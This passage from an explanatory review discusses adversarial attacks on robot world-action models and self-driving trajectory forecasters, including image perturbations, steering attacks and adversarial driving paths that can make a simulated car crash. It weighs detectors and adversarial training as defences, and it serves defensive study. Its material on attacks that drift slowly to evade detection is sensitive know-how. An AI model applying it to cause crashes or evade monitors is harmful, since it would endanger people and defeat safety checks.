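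A prediction-error detector might still catch the attack. Li and colleagues compared predictions made with and without the attack, whereas such a detector compares a prediction with what the camera later records. If the model predicts that the gripper will close on a cup but the arm moves past it, the difference should be visible in later images. A perturbation of eight grey levels is too weak to hide a displaced arm. However, the alarm could come late, because the actions often started out plausible and drifted gradually.

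A separate model could also predict the result of the chosen actions before the robot carries them out, and the system could raise an alarm if this result differed from the predicted future. Li and colleagues identify agreement between the two as the property that matters for safety, but they did not test any defence. Their results suggest that the second model should be quite different from the first. Perturbations computed for one model were only 2.0 to 4.7 percentage points less effective on another, and the models shared the same pretrained video network.

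All these tests took place in simulation with direct access to the digital images. Finding a perturbation for each new plan took 2.6 to 31 seconds, depending on the model and the effort spent, which is too slow for most robots in motion. Li and colleagues note that they did not optimize the software for speed.

*SteerTrace* (2026) describes an attack that steers a world-action model towards a chosen action instead of just making it fail. It also mentions earlier work, *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, that corrupted the predicted future and then detected the corruption with a denoiser, a network that removes noise. This defence detects corrupted predictions, so it may be less useful against an attacker who tries to leave the prediction unchanged.

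### Real driving that defeats a forecaster

An attacker can cause a large forecast error without touching any sensor or software, by driving a real car in a way the forecaster predicts badly. The victim's perception is then correct. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, used a model of vehicle dynamics to search for realistic paths of this kind. The paths raised the forecasters' errors by more than 50% on general measures and by 37% on measures that reflect the effect on planning. In simulation, these paths could make a self-driving car leave the road or hit another vehicle. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) also found forecasters generally vulnerable and named hard braking as one possible result.

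An error threshold low enough to catch these paths would probably also flag many ordinary turns. The attack raised prediction error by 50%, while MoCAR's final error was 86% higher for road users who changed direction than for the others, although the two figures come from different models and data.

An alarm would also lead to the wrong response if it made the car treat its sensors as unreliable. A second sensor whose readings match the first's could clear the alarm, as with a pedestrian who steps out. Very short forecasts would also help, because a real car cannot move far from its predicted position in 0.1 seconds. Neither study tested these measures as part of an attack detector.

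Cao and colleagues tested adversarial training, in which the forecaster is trained on the attacker's paths as well as normal ones, and found that it mitigated the attacks. If this lowers the error on unusual real driving, it should also reduce false alarms. But training on more kinds of movement may also lower the error on false tracks, letting more of them pass as real, so a defender would need to measure the error on spoofed objects again after the training.
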